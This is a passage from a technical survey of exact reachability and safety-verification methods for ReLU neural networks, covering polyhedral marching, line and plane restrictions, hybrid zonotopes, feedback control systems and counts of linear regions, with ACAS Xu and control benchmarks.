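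In the two-neuron example, suppose the search starts at (0.8, 0.1). Both neurons are on, so the inequalities are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, plus the four sides of the square. Of those sides, only x₁ ≤ 1 is needed, because the other three touch the piece at a corner at most. The three remaining inequalities describe the right-hand triangle. Crossing x₁ + x₂ = 0 leads to the piece with only h₂ on, and crossing x₁ − x₂ = 0 leads to the piece with only h₁ on. The search doesn't cross x₁ = 1, because it is the edge of the input set. Both new pieces lead to the fourth, where neither neuron is on. All of that piece's neighbours are already known, so the search ends with four pieces.

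### Several neurons on one facet

In the example, crossing a facet switches exactly one neuron. In deeper networks, several neurons can switch at the same facet, and when a neuron in an earlier layer switches, it can change the function that a later neuron computes.

Suppose a network has one input x, two first-layer neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third neuron that receives their sum and so computes |x|. The first neuron is on only for positive x, the second only for negative x, and the third for both. All three values reach zero at x = 0, but only the first two neurons switch between on and off there.

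The 2020 algorithm gets this case wrong. It goes through the layers in order and recomputes each neuron's inequality using the new states of the earlier neurons. It then checks whether the neuron's old inequality defined the facet or its value was zero throughout the old piece. If either is true, it turns the neuron off when its new value is zero everywhere and flips it otherwise. Starting from positive x, it therefore flips all three neurons. The resulting pattern, with only the second neuron on, requires x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, so it describes just the point x = 0, and the search never reaches the negative half of the line.

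A later version of the algorithm chooses the state by sign instead:

- If the neuron's value isn't zero on the whole facet, keep its state.
- If it is zero on the whole facet, recompute its affine function for the other side. Turn the neuron on if the function is positive there, and off if it is negative or zero.

In the |x| network, the third neuron's new function is −x, which is positive for negative x, so the neuron correctly stays on.

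The first part of the rule follows from continuity. Suppose a neuron is on in the old piece and its value is nonzero somewhere on the facet. Its value is then positive at every point inside the facet, and remains positive just beyond it. The same argument works for neurons that are off. Since the rule determines the state of every neuron, one layer at a time, each facet has only one piece on its far side.

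The faulty case occurs only when a deeper neuron reaches zero exactly where an earlier one switches. Non-zero biases usually prevent this, but Vincent and Schwager say neurons with equivalent constraints are not uncommon. Their ACAS Xu verdicts match the other tools' verdicts in their tests, which is some evidence that the problem did not affect the results.

### Does the search reach every piece?

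Vincent and Schwager argue that the search finds every piece because the pieces are connected through their neighbours. If the input set is convex, a straight line from a point inside the starting piece to a point inside any other piece stays within the set. The line might pass through a corner or another face with fewer dimensions than a facet, but moving one endpoint slightly avoids this. The line then crosses a series of facets, and the search can follow the same route.

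The program has to store the patterns it has seen so that it doesn't keep revisiting the same pieces. A pattern for an ACAS Xu network takes 300 bits, so half a million pieces need about 19 megabytes. The program can write each piece's inequalities and affine function to disk as soon as it has computed them. A method that finishes each layer for all sets before starting the next has to keep every intermediate polytope and matrix in memory, because later neurons may split them again. A depth-first search such as nnenum's also avoids keeping them all in memory, and it needs no list of patterns because splitting never produces the same piece twice.

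### Forward and backward reachable sets

Each piece comes as a list of inequalities Ax ≤ b and an affine function y = Cx + d, the same information as a transformation tuple. To trace an unsafe set back, the program adds the traced inequalities to those of the piece, as before. Vincent and Schwager call the result a backward reachable set. The program can trace several output sets in one search by repeating this step for each set.

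To find the forward reachable set, these methods compute inequalities for the image of each piece. When the matrix C in a piece's affine map Cx + d is not invertible, this requires the slow projection that star sets avoid. A program can avoid it too by storing the image as a star with centre d, basis C and constraints Ax ≤ b. Projection is also unnecessary if only the unsafe inputs are needed.

Because RPM finishes one piece at a time, it can check each piece immediately and stop at the first that contains an unsafe input. In the two-neuron example, the piece around (0.8, 0.1) contains the trapezoid x₁ ≥ 0.75, so a search for a single violation would end after one piece. Finding the whole unsafe input region still requires checking all four pieces.

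### ACAS Xu results

Vincent and Schwager tested property 3 on four ACAS Xu networks, with one processor core for each tool. Marabou is a successor to Reluplex.

| Network | Verdict | RPM, seconds | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
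| N₅,₆ | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM was more than 500 times faster than the face-lattice method on the two unsafe networks, but this is little evidence of how well its search works. StarV later found that N₁,₇ violates property 3 on its entire input set, so running the network once on any input in that set would have found a counterexample. A harder test would use a network whose unsafe region is small and far from the starting point. RPM might then have to visit most of the pieces before finding a violation.

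The safe networks give a better comparison because every method has to cover the whole input set. On these networks, RPM took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. One likely reason is that RPM tests the full list of inequalities again for every piece, while a layer-by-layer method reuses each early split for all the pieces that descend from it. RPM was still faster than Marabou, and more than 11 times faster than Reluplex.

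Vincent and Schwager's method can stop at the first unsafe output, and so can nnenum's depth-first search. Vincent and Schwager present early stopping as an advantage over all existing exact reachability methods, which they say must compute the complete reachable set before giving a verdict. That is true of the face-lattice method they tested, but not of nnenum, also from 2020.

### Networks applied many times in a row

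RPM was designed mainly for control. If a network predicts a machine's next state from its current one, 50 copies joined end to end predict the state 50 steps later. The combined network is deep, but it has no more inputs than the original.

Vincent and Schwager tried this with a model of a damped pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular velocity. The network has 12 hidden neurons and predicts 0.1 seconds ahead, so 50 copies have 600 neurons and cover five seconds. For starting angles within 90° of the rest position and speeds of up to 90° per second, the combined network has 2,781 pieces. Computing them and their images took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. All the images fall inside the starting set, so a pendulum that starts in the set is back in it after every 50 steps, though it could leave in between.

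Tracing back exposed a fault in the model. The target was a small set around the rest position, with angles within 5° and speeds within 2° per second. Only states with positive starting angles reached it after 50 steps. A real pendulum behaves symmetrically, so states with negative starting angles should reach it too. Simulating a few trajectories might not have revealed the fault.

Vincent and Schwager (2025), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, extended the method to regions of attraction, which are sets of states from which a system eventually settles at a stable fixed point. The system maps such a point to itself and returns to it after a small disturbance. On a piece with function Cx + d, a fixed point solves Cx + d = x and must lie inside the piece. It is stable if all eigenvalues of C have magnitude below one. The program finds a small polytope around the stable fixed point from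 which the system is known to converge, then computes which states reach that polytope after a given number of steps.

The paper reports a 15-fold speed-up for this calculation, comparing two versions of RPM rather than RPM with other verifiers. The faster version applies when the network is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous, maps different inputs to different outputs, and has a continuous inverse. The set of inputs that lead to a connected target is then also connected, so the search only needs to continue from pieces that contain some of those inputs. If the network is not a homeomorphism, those inputs could form separate sets, and the restricted search might miss one.

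The network is guaranteed to be a homeomorphism if, for each r from 1 to the number of inputs, the determinant of the first r rows and columns of the matrix C is non-zero and has the same sign on all pieces. The two-neuron example fails this test because C is zero where both neurons are off. Composing homeomorphisms gives another homeomorphism, so testing the one-step network is enough.

The experiment used a learned model of the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a nonlinear system. The one-step network has 40 hidden neurons and 248 pieces. Ten copies have 33,946 pieces, but the restricted search visited only 2,735 of them and took one minute instead of 16.

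In the largest experiment, a network steers a taxiing aeroplane using images from a camera on its wing. Vincent and Schwager combined this network with two other learned models, one that generates the camera image from the aeroplane's position and heading and one that predicts the aeroplane's next state. The combined ReLU network has two inputs, the distance from the runway's centre line and the heading error. Computing its 93,298 pieces took 44 hours. Two of its three fixed points are stable, and their regions of attraction after 51 steps consist of 13,805 polytopes. These results apply to the learned models, and the steering could differ if a real camera image differs from the generated one.

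The restricted search could also help with safety checks on networks that aren't homeomorphisms. If a faster tool has already found one unsafe input, the search could start there and continue only from pieces that contain unsafe inputs. This would find the connected part of the unsafe region around that input. Finding any separate unsafe regions would require a full search.

### Looking only along a line or a plane

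*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reduces the problem in a different way, by finding the network's linear pieces only along a line segment in the input space. Its algorithm, ExactLine, still goes through the network layer by layer, but each set is an interval with two endpoints. When a neuron switches inside an interval, the algorithm finds the new endpoint with the edge formula from vertex methods.

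In the two-neuron example, the segment x₂ = 0.5 with x₁ from −1 to 1 has three pieces, because the first neuron switches where x₁ + 0.5 = 0 and the second where x₁ − 0.5 = 0.

| x₁ | Neurons on | (y₁, y₂) | Unsafe part, y₁ ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | neither | (0, 0) | none |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | h₁ only | (x₁ + 0.5, x₁ + 0.5) | none |
| 0.5 to 1 | h₁ and h₂ | (2x₁, 1) | x₁ ≥ 0.75 |

The unsafe part runs from 0.75 to 1, which is an eighth of the segment. This result is complete for inputs on the segment, and every input in the unsafe part is a real violation. But the segment misses both unsafe triangles, because it never enters the piece with only h₂ on and crosses the piece with only h₁ on where that piece is safe.

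Finding no unsafe inputs on a segment does not prove that the rest of the input set is safe. On the segment x₁ = 0.4, with x₂ running from −1 to 1, y₁ never exceeds 1.4, so every input on it is safe, but there are unsafe inputs elsewhere in the set.

Checking many segments can at least give an estimate of how much of a box is unsafe. If the segments are placed at random and all run parallel to one side of the box, the average unsafe share of a segment equals the unsafe share of the box. Each segment covers infinitely many inputs, so the estimate varies less than one made from the same number of random points, but it still can't prove that a network is safe.

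Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to find the decision boundaries of an ACAS Xu network, the places where its advice changes. Within each interval of a segment, all five scores are affine functions of position, so solving one linear equation finds where two scores are equal. Earlier plots of these boundaries used a finite sample of inputs, which can miss a strip of different advice narrower than the gap between sampled points. ExactLine finds every such strip that crosses a segment it analyses, but it can miss strips that lie between segments.

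*SyReNN* closes those gaps within a plane by splitting polygons instead of intervals. With the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds fixed, it maps the network's advice exactly for every distance and angle of the intruder. The map holds only for those fixed values, so a full safety check of an ACAS Xu network would still have to cover the other three dimensions. Some repair methods use SyReNN's pieces to decide which inputs to correct.

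### What the tools store

SplineCam, which Humayun and colleagues introduced in 2023, also draws exact pieces and decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices. Within each existing polygon, it finds where the next layer's boundaries cross, treats the crossings and line segments as a graph, and reads off the graph's cycles as the new polygons. The edge-subdivision method is not limited to slices, but it must store the corners and edges of the whole subdivision, so it faces the same growth in high dimensions as other vertex methods.

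| Method | Input set | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| RPM | polytope of any dimension | the activation pattern, the inequalities for the facets, and the affine function |
| Edge subdivision | bounded polytope | corners and edges shared between pieces, with their signs for each neuron |
| ExactLine | line segment | two endpoints and their outputs |
| SyReNN | polygon in a plane | corners in order and their outputs |
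| SplineCam | polygon in a plane | corners in order and the affine function |

All of these methods record enough to trace outputs back to inputs. RPM and SplineCam store each region's affine function directly, while ExactLine and SyReNN store paired inputs and outputs that determine it. Edge subdivision stores signs, which give the activation pattern of each piece and therefore its affine function.

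## Can a single set hold all the linear regions?

The methods so far store the pieces as a list, which can have hundreds of thousands of entries. A hybrid zonotope describes the whole union with one set of matrices, whose dimensions grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Tracing unsafe outputs back to inputs then takes almost no computation. Analysing the result is difficult, because even checking whether the unsafe input region is empty requires a search.

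### Coefficients with only two values

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose coefficients, besides staying between −1 and 1, must satisfy linear equations. This is enough to describe any polytope, as the inequalities of a star set are. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, added a second group of coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. A hybrid zonotope is the set

{c + Gξ + Hσ : Kξ + Lσ = r, −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1, σₖ = −1 or 1}.

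The vector c is the centre, the columns of G and H are the continuous and two-valued generators, and K, L and r define the equations. For example, 2.5 + 0.2ξ + 0.25σ describes two separate intervals, from 2.05 to 2.45 and from 2.55 to 2.95.

Once σ is fixed, Hσ only moves the centre and Lσ only changes the right-hand side of the equations. What remains is the constrained zonotope

{(c + Hσ) + Gξ : Kξ = r − Lσ, −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1}.

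Each choice of σ therefore selects one polytope, so k two-valued coefficients describe a union of up to 2ᵏ polytopes. For some choices, no ξ satisfies the equations, so the polytope is empty. We call the other choices admissible.

### From one ReLU to a whole network

The graph of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. If the value z entering a ReLU ranges from −ℓ to u, with ℓ and u positive, the graph consists of two line segments, one from (−ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe both segments with four continuous coefficients and one two-valued coefficient. Written out, with h for the neuron's output, their formula is

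z = u/2 − (ℓ/2)(ξ₁ + σ) − (u/2)ξ₂,

h = u/2 − (u/2)ξ₂,

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + σ = 1, ξ₂ + ξ₄ − σ = 1.

If σ = 1, the last equation requires ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, so ξ₂ = 1. Then h is 0 and z runs from −ℓ to 0, so the neuron is off. If σ = −1, the other equation requires ξ₁ = 1. Then z and h are equal and run from 0 to u, so the neuron is on. σ is therefore the neuron's entry in the activation pattern, with −1 for on and 1 for off.

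*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) presents a different formula of the same size. It intersects a parallelogram with two shifted copies, each touching the original along one of the segments.

To build the graph of a whole network, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Start with the input set, written as a hybrid zonotope.
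2. Apply the layer's affine map to the centre and the generators.
3. For each neuron, add a ReLU graph and an equation that sets its z to the value the affine map gives.
4. Keep the h coordinates as the input to the next layer, and return to step 2.
5. After the output layer, put the rows that describe x back above the rows that describe N(x).

The result is the graph set {(x, N(x)) : x ∈ I}. Step 5 works because the ξ at the output still include the input's coefficients, with their original meaning. Ortiz and colleagues call this property memory, and it also links a star to its input.

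Each neuron adds four continuous generators, one two-valued generator and three equations. Two of the equations come from the ReLU graph and one comes from step 3. *zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox that builds these sets, uses the same counts. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 300 neurons, the set has 1,205 continuous generators, 300 two-valued generators and 900 equations. Neither Ortiz and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried a network of that size.

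Each extra input adds only one generator, so these sets can handle many inputs, unlike vertex methods. Ortiz and colleagues analysed a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons. Its graph set has 824 continuous generators, 10 two-valued generators and 30 equations. The network classified 99.5% of its test images correctly. But when every pixel could vary by about 0.3 standard deviations around the average image of a digit, some of the possible outputs were misclassifications.

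The interval from −ℓ to u has to contain every value that can enter the neuron. If it is too narrow, the equations exclude some inputs from the graph set, and tracing back can miss unsafe inputs. The set stays exact even when the interval is wider than necessary.

### Tracing back by deleting rows

Write F for the graph set and U for the unsafe set. The unsafe input region is

{x : (x, y) ∈ F for some y ∈ U}.

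To find the inputs whose outputs lie in U, a program intersects F with the condition y ∈ U, then deletes the rows for y from the centre and the generators. If U is a half-space, the intersection adds one continuous coefficient and one equation. Deleting the rows is a projection, which takes a lot of computation for polytopes in half-space form. It takes little here because the coefficients that produced y stay in the description, so nothing has to be eliminated.

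Because F pairs each input x only with N(x), an input belongs to the result exactly when N(x) is unsafe. The result is a single hybrid zonotope, even if it consists of many polytopes. A union of hybrid zonotopes is also a hybrid zonotope, so U can be a union. For example, the four half-spaces of ACAS Xu property 5, cut off at bounds that contain all the outputs, could form a single unsafe set.

In the two-neuron example, both neurons receive values between −2 and 2, so ℓ = u = 2. Write q₁ and q₂ for the ξ₂ of the first and second neuron. The ReLU formula then gives h₁ = 1 − q₁ and h₂ = 1 − q₂, so

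y₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 2 − q₁ − q₂.

The graph set has 2 + 8 = 10 continuous coefficients, two two-valued coefficients and six equations. The unsafe condition y₁ ≥ 1.5 becomes q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0.5. As an equation with a new coefficient t between −1 and 1, this is

q₁ + q₂ + 1.25t = −0.75.

When t is −1, y₁ is 1.5, and when t is 1, y₁ is 4, the largest value that coefficients between −1 and 1 allow. Deleting the rows for y₁ and y₂ leaves the unsafe input region as one set with 11 continuous coefficients, two two-valued ones and seven equations. The four choices of σ match the four pieces of the network:

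| σ₁ | σ₂ | Neurons on | Unsafe condition | Unsafe part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | h₁ and h₂ | q₁ + q₂ ≤ 0.5 | the trapezoid |
| −1 | 1 | h₁ only | q₂ = 1, so q₁ ≤ −0.5 | the upper triangle |
| 1 | −1 | h₂ only | q₁ = 1, so q₂ ≤ −0.5 | the lower triangle |
| 1 | 1 | neither | q₁ = q₂ = 1, so 2 ≤ 0.5 | none |

All four choices are admissible for the graph set, and three remain admissible for the unsafe region.

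Ortiz and colleagues report a one-to-one match between admissible choices and activation patterns in one of their networks. The match can fail when two neurons have the same boundary. In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both neurons receive zero at x = 0. Zero belongs to both segments of a ReLU graph, so all four choices are admissible, but only three activation patterns occur. The extra choice adds no points to the set, but it makes counts of pieces less reliable.

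### Why checking for emptiness needs integer programming

The network is safe if the unsafe input region is empty. When the region is stored as a list of polytopes, checking this takes one linear program per polytope. For a hybrid zonotope, the check is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only discrete values. It must find values of ξ and σ that satisfy all the equations, or show that there are none. Bird and colleagues note that deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete.

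Without the restriction on σ, the problem would be an ordinary linear program, but its answer could be wrong. Suppose σ could be any number from −1 to 1. With σ = 0, ξ₁ = 1, ξ₂ = 0, ξ₃ = 0 and ξ₄ = 1, a neuron in the example receives 0 and outputs 1. If both neurons do this at the input (0, 0), y₁ is 2 although the true output is 0, and the linear program would count the origin as unsafe.

The relaxed program is still useful because if it has no solution, the region is certainly empty. Mixed-integer solvers apply this test repeatedly. They fix some of the two-valued coefficients, relax the others and solve the resulting linear program. If it has no solution, they can discard every activation pattern that includes those choices. This often saves much work, but in the worst case the solver must still check exponentially many combinations.

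The same kind of program can find the smallest or largest value of a coordinate over the region. Solving four of them would show that the example's unsafe inputs lie in the box 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, without listing the three polygons.

### Listing the pieces

Some tasks, such as adding up the polytopes' volumes, need the polytopes themselves. The program must then find every admissible choice of σ, and there may be exponentially many. Bird and colleagues organise this search as a binary tree in which each level fixes one coefficient. When an operation adds coefficients, they extend only the nonempty branches. Doing this after each layer of a network is much like splitting sets layer by layer, and it has the same exponential worst case. They recommend hybrid zonotopes mainly for analyses that can avoid converting the set into individual polytopes.

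The number of admissible choices can be far below the maximum. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), and only 829 of its 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) choices were admissible. Ten two-valued coefficients could number 829 pieces, but Bird and colleagues' method for removing surplus coefficients requires the list of admissible choices first.

Avoiding the search altogether can require a much larger set representation. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) considers a network that scores locations on a map, where scores above a threshold mark obstacles. Finding the obstacles is the same operation as tracing back an unsafe output. The paper rewrites the set so that relaxing the two-valued coefficients gives exactly its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the convex hull took 2,047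 generators and 1,792 equations, while the network's graph set needs 102 generators and 60 equations by the usual count.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes, says that these sets work only on small networks so far because of the mixed-integer programs involved.

### Adding a controlled system

Researchers have used hybrid zonotopes mostly for feedback systems, in which a network controls a machine. As before, the state x becomes Ax + B·N(x) after one time step, where A and B come from a model of the machine. The backward reachable set of a target T, such as a set of unsafe states, contains every state that the system moves into T.

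The graph set already contains the pairs (x, N(x)), so one only has to replace the condition N(x) ∈ U by

Ax + B·N(x) ∈ T

and delete the rows for N(x) as before. Constructing the graph set involves only the network and the set of states under study. The model enters through this one condition. With A equal to zero and B equal to the identity, the condition is N(x) ∈ T, and the result is the unsafe input region of the network alone. With any other model, exactness means exactness for that model, and a machine that moves differently may reach unsafe states from elsewhere.

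To go back several steps, Zhang and colleagues use each backward set as the next target. Every step adds another copy of the network's coefficients, so the set's description grows linearly with the number of steps. They tested this on models of an object moving along a line, described by its position and speed, and a ground robot moving in a plane. In both, the network has hidden layers of ten and five neurons and imitates a controller that plans ahead by optimisation. Extra ReLUs keep each control signal between −1 and 1.

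| | Object on a line | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden neurons | 15 | 15 |
| ReLUs added to limit the control signals | 2 | 4 |
| Steps | 5 | 5 |
| Two-valued coefficients in the last set | 85 | 95 |
| Continuous coefficients | 352 | 404 |
| Equations | 265 | 305 |
| Seconds to build all five sets | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Seconds for the mixed-integer programs | 0.639 | 0.745 |

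Building the sets takes little time because it only involves multiplying and stacking matrices. Most of the time goes into the emptiness checks, which test whether any starting state lies in a backward set. For the object on a line, these checks proved that no trajectory from the chosen starting set enters the unsafe region within five steps. Two earlier methods that over-approximate the backward sets took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds to compute them, and both raised a false alarm.

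The largest program in that test had 85 two-valued coefficients, or about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, yet the solver finished all five programs in well under a second. This is encouraging but only weak evidence of how fast the solver would be on larger networks, because its speed depends on how many combinations it can discard early.

The repeated calculation finds only trajectories that stay inside the chosen set of states at every step. In this example, the set includes positions and speeds from −40 to 40. An object that begins in the starting set cannot leave that range in five steps with control signals of at most 1, so the restriction doesn't affect the safety proof.

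### Going forward in time

The forward calculation keeps the new state instead of the old one. Zhang and Xu were the first to work on it, in 2022. At each switching neuron, their construction split the set in two and took the union of the halves, each with its own copy of all the coefficients, so the number of coefficients could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adding a ReLU graph for each neuron avoids this copying.

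Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, computed the states that an object on a line can reach in two steps under a three-layer network. They compared their method with several others on the same computer:

| Method | Seconds | Excess size of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| One hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | none |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | none |
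| Linear-programming bounds | 0.032 | 334% |
| The same, with the starting set divided | 2.297 | 23% |
| Semidefinite-programming bounds | 108.77 | 79% |
| The same, with the starting set divided | 5,222.91 | 33% |

Semidefinite programming is a slower and more general form of convex optimisation. The methods in the first two rows are both exact, so comparing them shows the effect of the set representation. The hybrid zonotope took about half as long as the other method. A test with a four-variable model of sideways motion gave a similar result, 0.062 seconds against 0.110, but covered only one step. For the object on a line, the unsafe region was a star, which is not convex. A single hybrid zonotope described it, and the safety check took 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.063 for the method that used lists.

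Ortiz and colleagues followed a similar system for five steps and kept all six states, including the starting one, in one vector. Their controller has 12 hidden neurons, so over the five steps the set has 60 two-valued coefficients, but only 8 of the 2⁶⁰ choices of values are admissible. Each admissible choice corresponds to one sequence of linear control rules, and together they divide the starting set according to the sequence its states follow.

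### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries hidden values from one time step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, build a set of pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is a starting state and xₜ is the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x₁ to a given starting set and keeping the xₜ values gives the forward reachable set. Restricting xₜ to an unsafe set and keeping the x₁ values gives the backward reachable set.

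The program also reduces the number of two-valued coefficients by first computing bounds on the value entering each neuron. If the bounds show that the neuron is always on or always off, one line segment describes its graph and σ is unnecessary. Loose bounds can add unnecessary coefficients but don't make the set wrong. A user can also limit the number of two-valued coefficients, but the set is then an over-approximation.

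The test system consists of two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four hidden units models the carts, and another with eight imitates a controller. The 12 hidden units compute 48 values over the four time steps it takes to reach the fifth state. Only nine neurons needed a two-valued coefficient by then, up from three at the second state. The paper gives no running times.

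The experiment's code probably uses a linear output layer, although the paper assumes that every activation function is a ReLU, including the one on the output. With a ReLU there, no later state could have a negative entry, but the paper reports starting states that lead to the unsafe region, where the speed of the second cart is always negative.

Zhang and Xu then combine the backward set with the forward sets to describe unsafe trajectories. They correctly define these as the sequences that start in the backward set and follow the network, but in the experiment they compute them as a product of the five separate sets of states. This product can combine a starting state from one trajectory with later states from another. Keeping all five states in one vector, as Ortiz and colleagues do, would exclude such sequences.

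## How many linear regions must be computed, and how far do exact methods get?

An exact method has to process every piece of the input set, so its running time depends mainly on the number of pieces. In theory, that number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but trained networks with only a few inputs have far fewer pieces. They often have between a hundred and a million, and exact methods can list them all in seconds to hours. The fastest current verifiers can decide whether such a network is safe without listing the pieces, but they return at most one unsafe input.

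### Upper limits on the number of pieces

A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ possible activation patterns, so it has at most 2ᴺ linear regions. For an ACAS Xu network, this limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

When there are few inputs, most of these patterns are impossible. Each neuron in a single layer switches along a hyperplane, and m hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

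regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into flat parts, and each flat part divides one existing region in two. If R(m, d) is the largest possible number of regions, then

R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1),

and the sum above is the solution. Two neurons and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the four triangles of the two-neuron example. A third neuron could raise the number to seven, but not to eight. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the sum equals 2ᵐ and the limit is no improvement.

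With 50 neurons and five inputs, the limit is 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Each later layer cuts the existing pieces separately. Each piece still has at most five dimensions when it reaches the next layer, so the same limit applies again. Six such layers can therefore produce at most 2,369,936⁶ pieces, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

In 2017, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam tightened this product in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. They used the fact that a layer flattens a piece when few of its neurons are on. Suppose a layer of 50 neurons follows the two hidden neurons of the example. It can cut the piece with both neurons on into 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 parts. The two pieces with one neuron on arrive as line segments, which it can cut into 51 parts each, and the last piece arrives as a single point. The total is 1,379, while multiplying the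 limits of the two layers gives 4 × 1,276 = 5,104. For layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons, their general bound is the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers jₗ from 0 up to the smallest of d, nₗ and the values nₖ − jₖ of the earlier layers. For ACAS Xu, this gives 1.8 × 10³⁸ again, because layers of 50 neurons are so much wider than the five inputs.

Exponential growth with depth is possible, not just a weakness of the bounds. On the interval from 0 to 1, the two-neuron function

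t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives a zigzag with four pieces, and L copies in a row give 2ᴸ pieces from 2L neurons. A single layer with the same number of neurons could produce only 2L + 1.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio, 2014) extends this folding to several inputs. A layer of n neurons can fold each of d input directions into k parts, where k is n/d rounded down. This maps kᵈ boxes onto the same box, so every cut a later layer makes in that box appears in all kᵈ boxes. With 50 neurons per layer and five inputs, each folding layer multiplies the number of regions by 10⁵. Five folding layers followed by one ordinary layer give about 2.4 × 10³¹ regions. Some network with the shape of an ACAS Xu network therefore has at least that many regions, too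 many for any exact method to list.

### How many pieces trained networks have

Training rarely produces such folds. Hanin and Rolnick proved that a randomly initialised network with N neurons and d inputs has, on average, at most about Nᵈ/d! activation regions in a fixed cube of inputs, apart from constants that depend on how the weights and biases are drawn. The bound does not depend on the number of layers. In their experiments, the counts stayed at this order of magnitude during training, even on tasks designed to increase them. For 300 neurons and five inputs, Nᵈ/d! is about 2 × 10¹⁰.

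The counts for the ACAS Xu networks are well below even that. On the input set of property 1, Yang and colleagues counted between 39,810 and 1,295,596 output sets per network, or about 17 million for all 45. The largest count is about half of what the first layer alone could produce. The counts also depend heavily on the input set, ranging from 88 to 70,631 on the smaller set of property 3. Network N₁,₁ has the fewest output sets of all 45 on property 1 and the most on property 3, so a network's count on one input set does not reliably predict its count on another.

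Yang and colleagues also tested seven other networks. Three were trained to imitate mathematical functions, and four deeper ones join a controller and a model of the controlled system over several time steps. The limit in the table is the one-layer sum for all the ReLUs together, which is an upper bound only for the first three networks. The last three columns give running times in seconds for face lattices, exact stars in NNV, and a version of Marabou that divides the input set.

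| Inputs | Layers | ReLUs | One-layer limit | Output sets | Face lattices | Exact stars | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 125,251 | 16,760 | 25 | 635 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 125,251 | 4,339 | 8 | 53 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 500,501 | 192,709 | 803 | over 10 hours | 157 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 484 million | 25,312 | 449 | 1,824 | over 10 hours |
| 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 2.0 billion | 25,312 | 837 | 1,690 | over 10 hours |
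| 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 4.8 billion | 462,833 | 20,033 | over 10 hours | over 10 hours |
| 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 9.3 billion | 236,062 | 13,991 | over 10 hours | over 10 hours |

The first three counts overstate the number of pieces. To use several processors, Yang and colleagues first cut the input box of each one-layer network into 1,024 equal parts, for both their method and NNV. Unless a cut happens to follow a neuron's boundary, the cuts add at least 1,023 sets, and probably many more, because each piece that a cut crosses is counted twice. The first network therefore has at most about 15,700 pieces, an eighth of the limit.

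For the deep networks, size is a poor predictor of the number of output sets. The network with 2,292 ReLUs has the same number as the one with 1,427, and the largest network has about half as many as the second largest.

Networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of pieces. ReluSplitter, which supplied one of the benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It does this by making neurons that were always on or always off switch between the two. A simple way to add switching is to replace an always-on value z with c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z), which equals z but whose ReLUs switch at z = c.

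### Why the number of inputs matters so much

Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete has two parts. First, a violation is easy to confirm because, given the activation pattern of an unsafe input, a single linear program can check that the pattern's linear region contains an unsafe input. Second, verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

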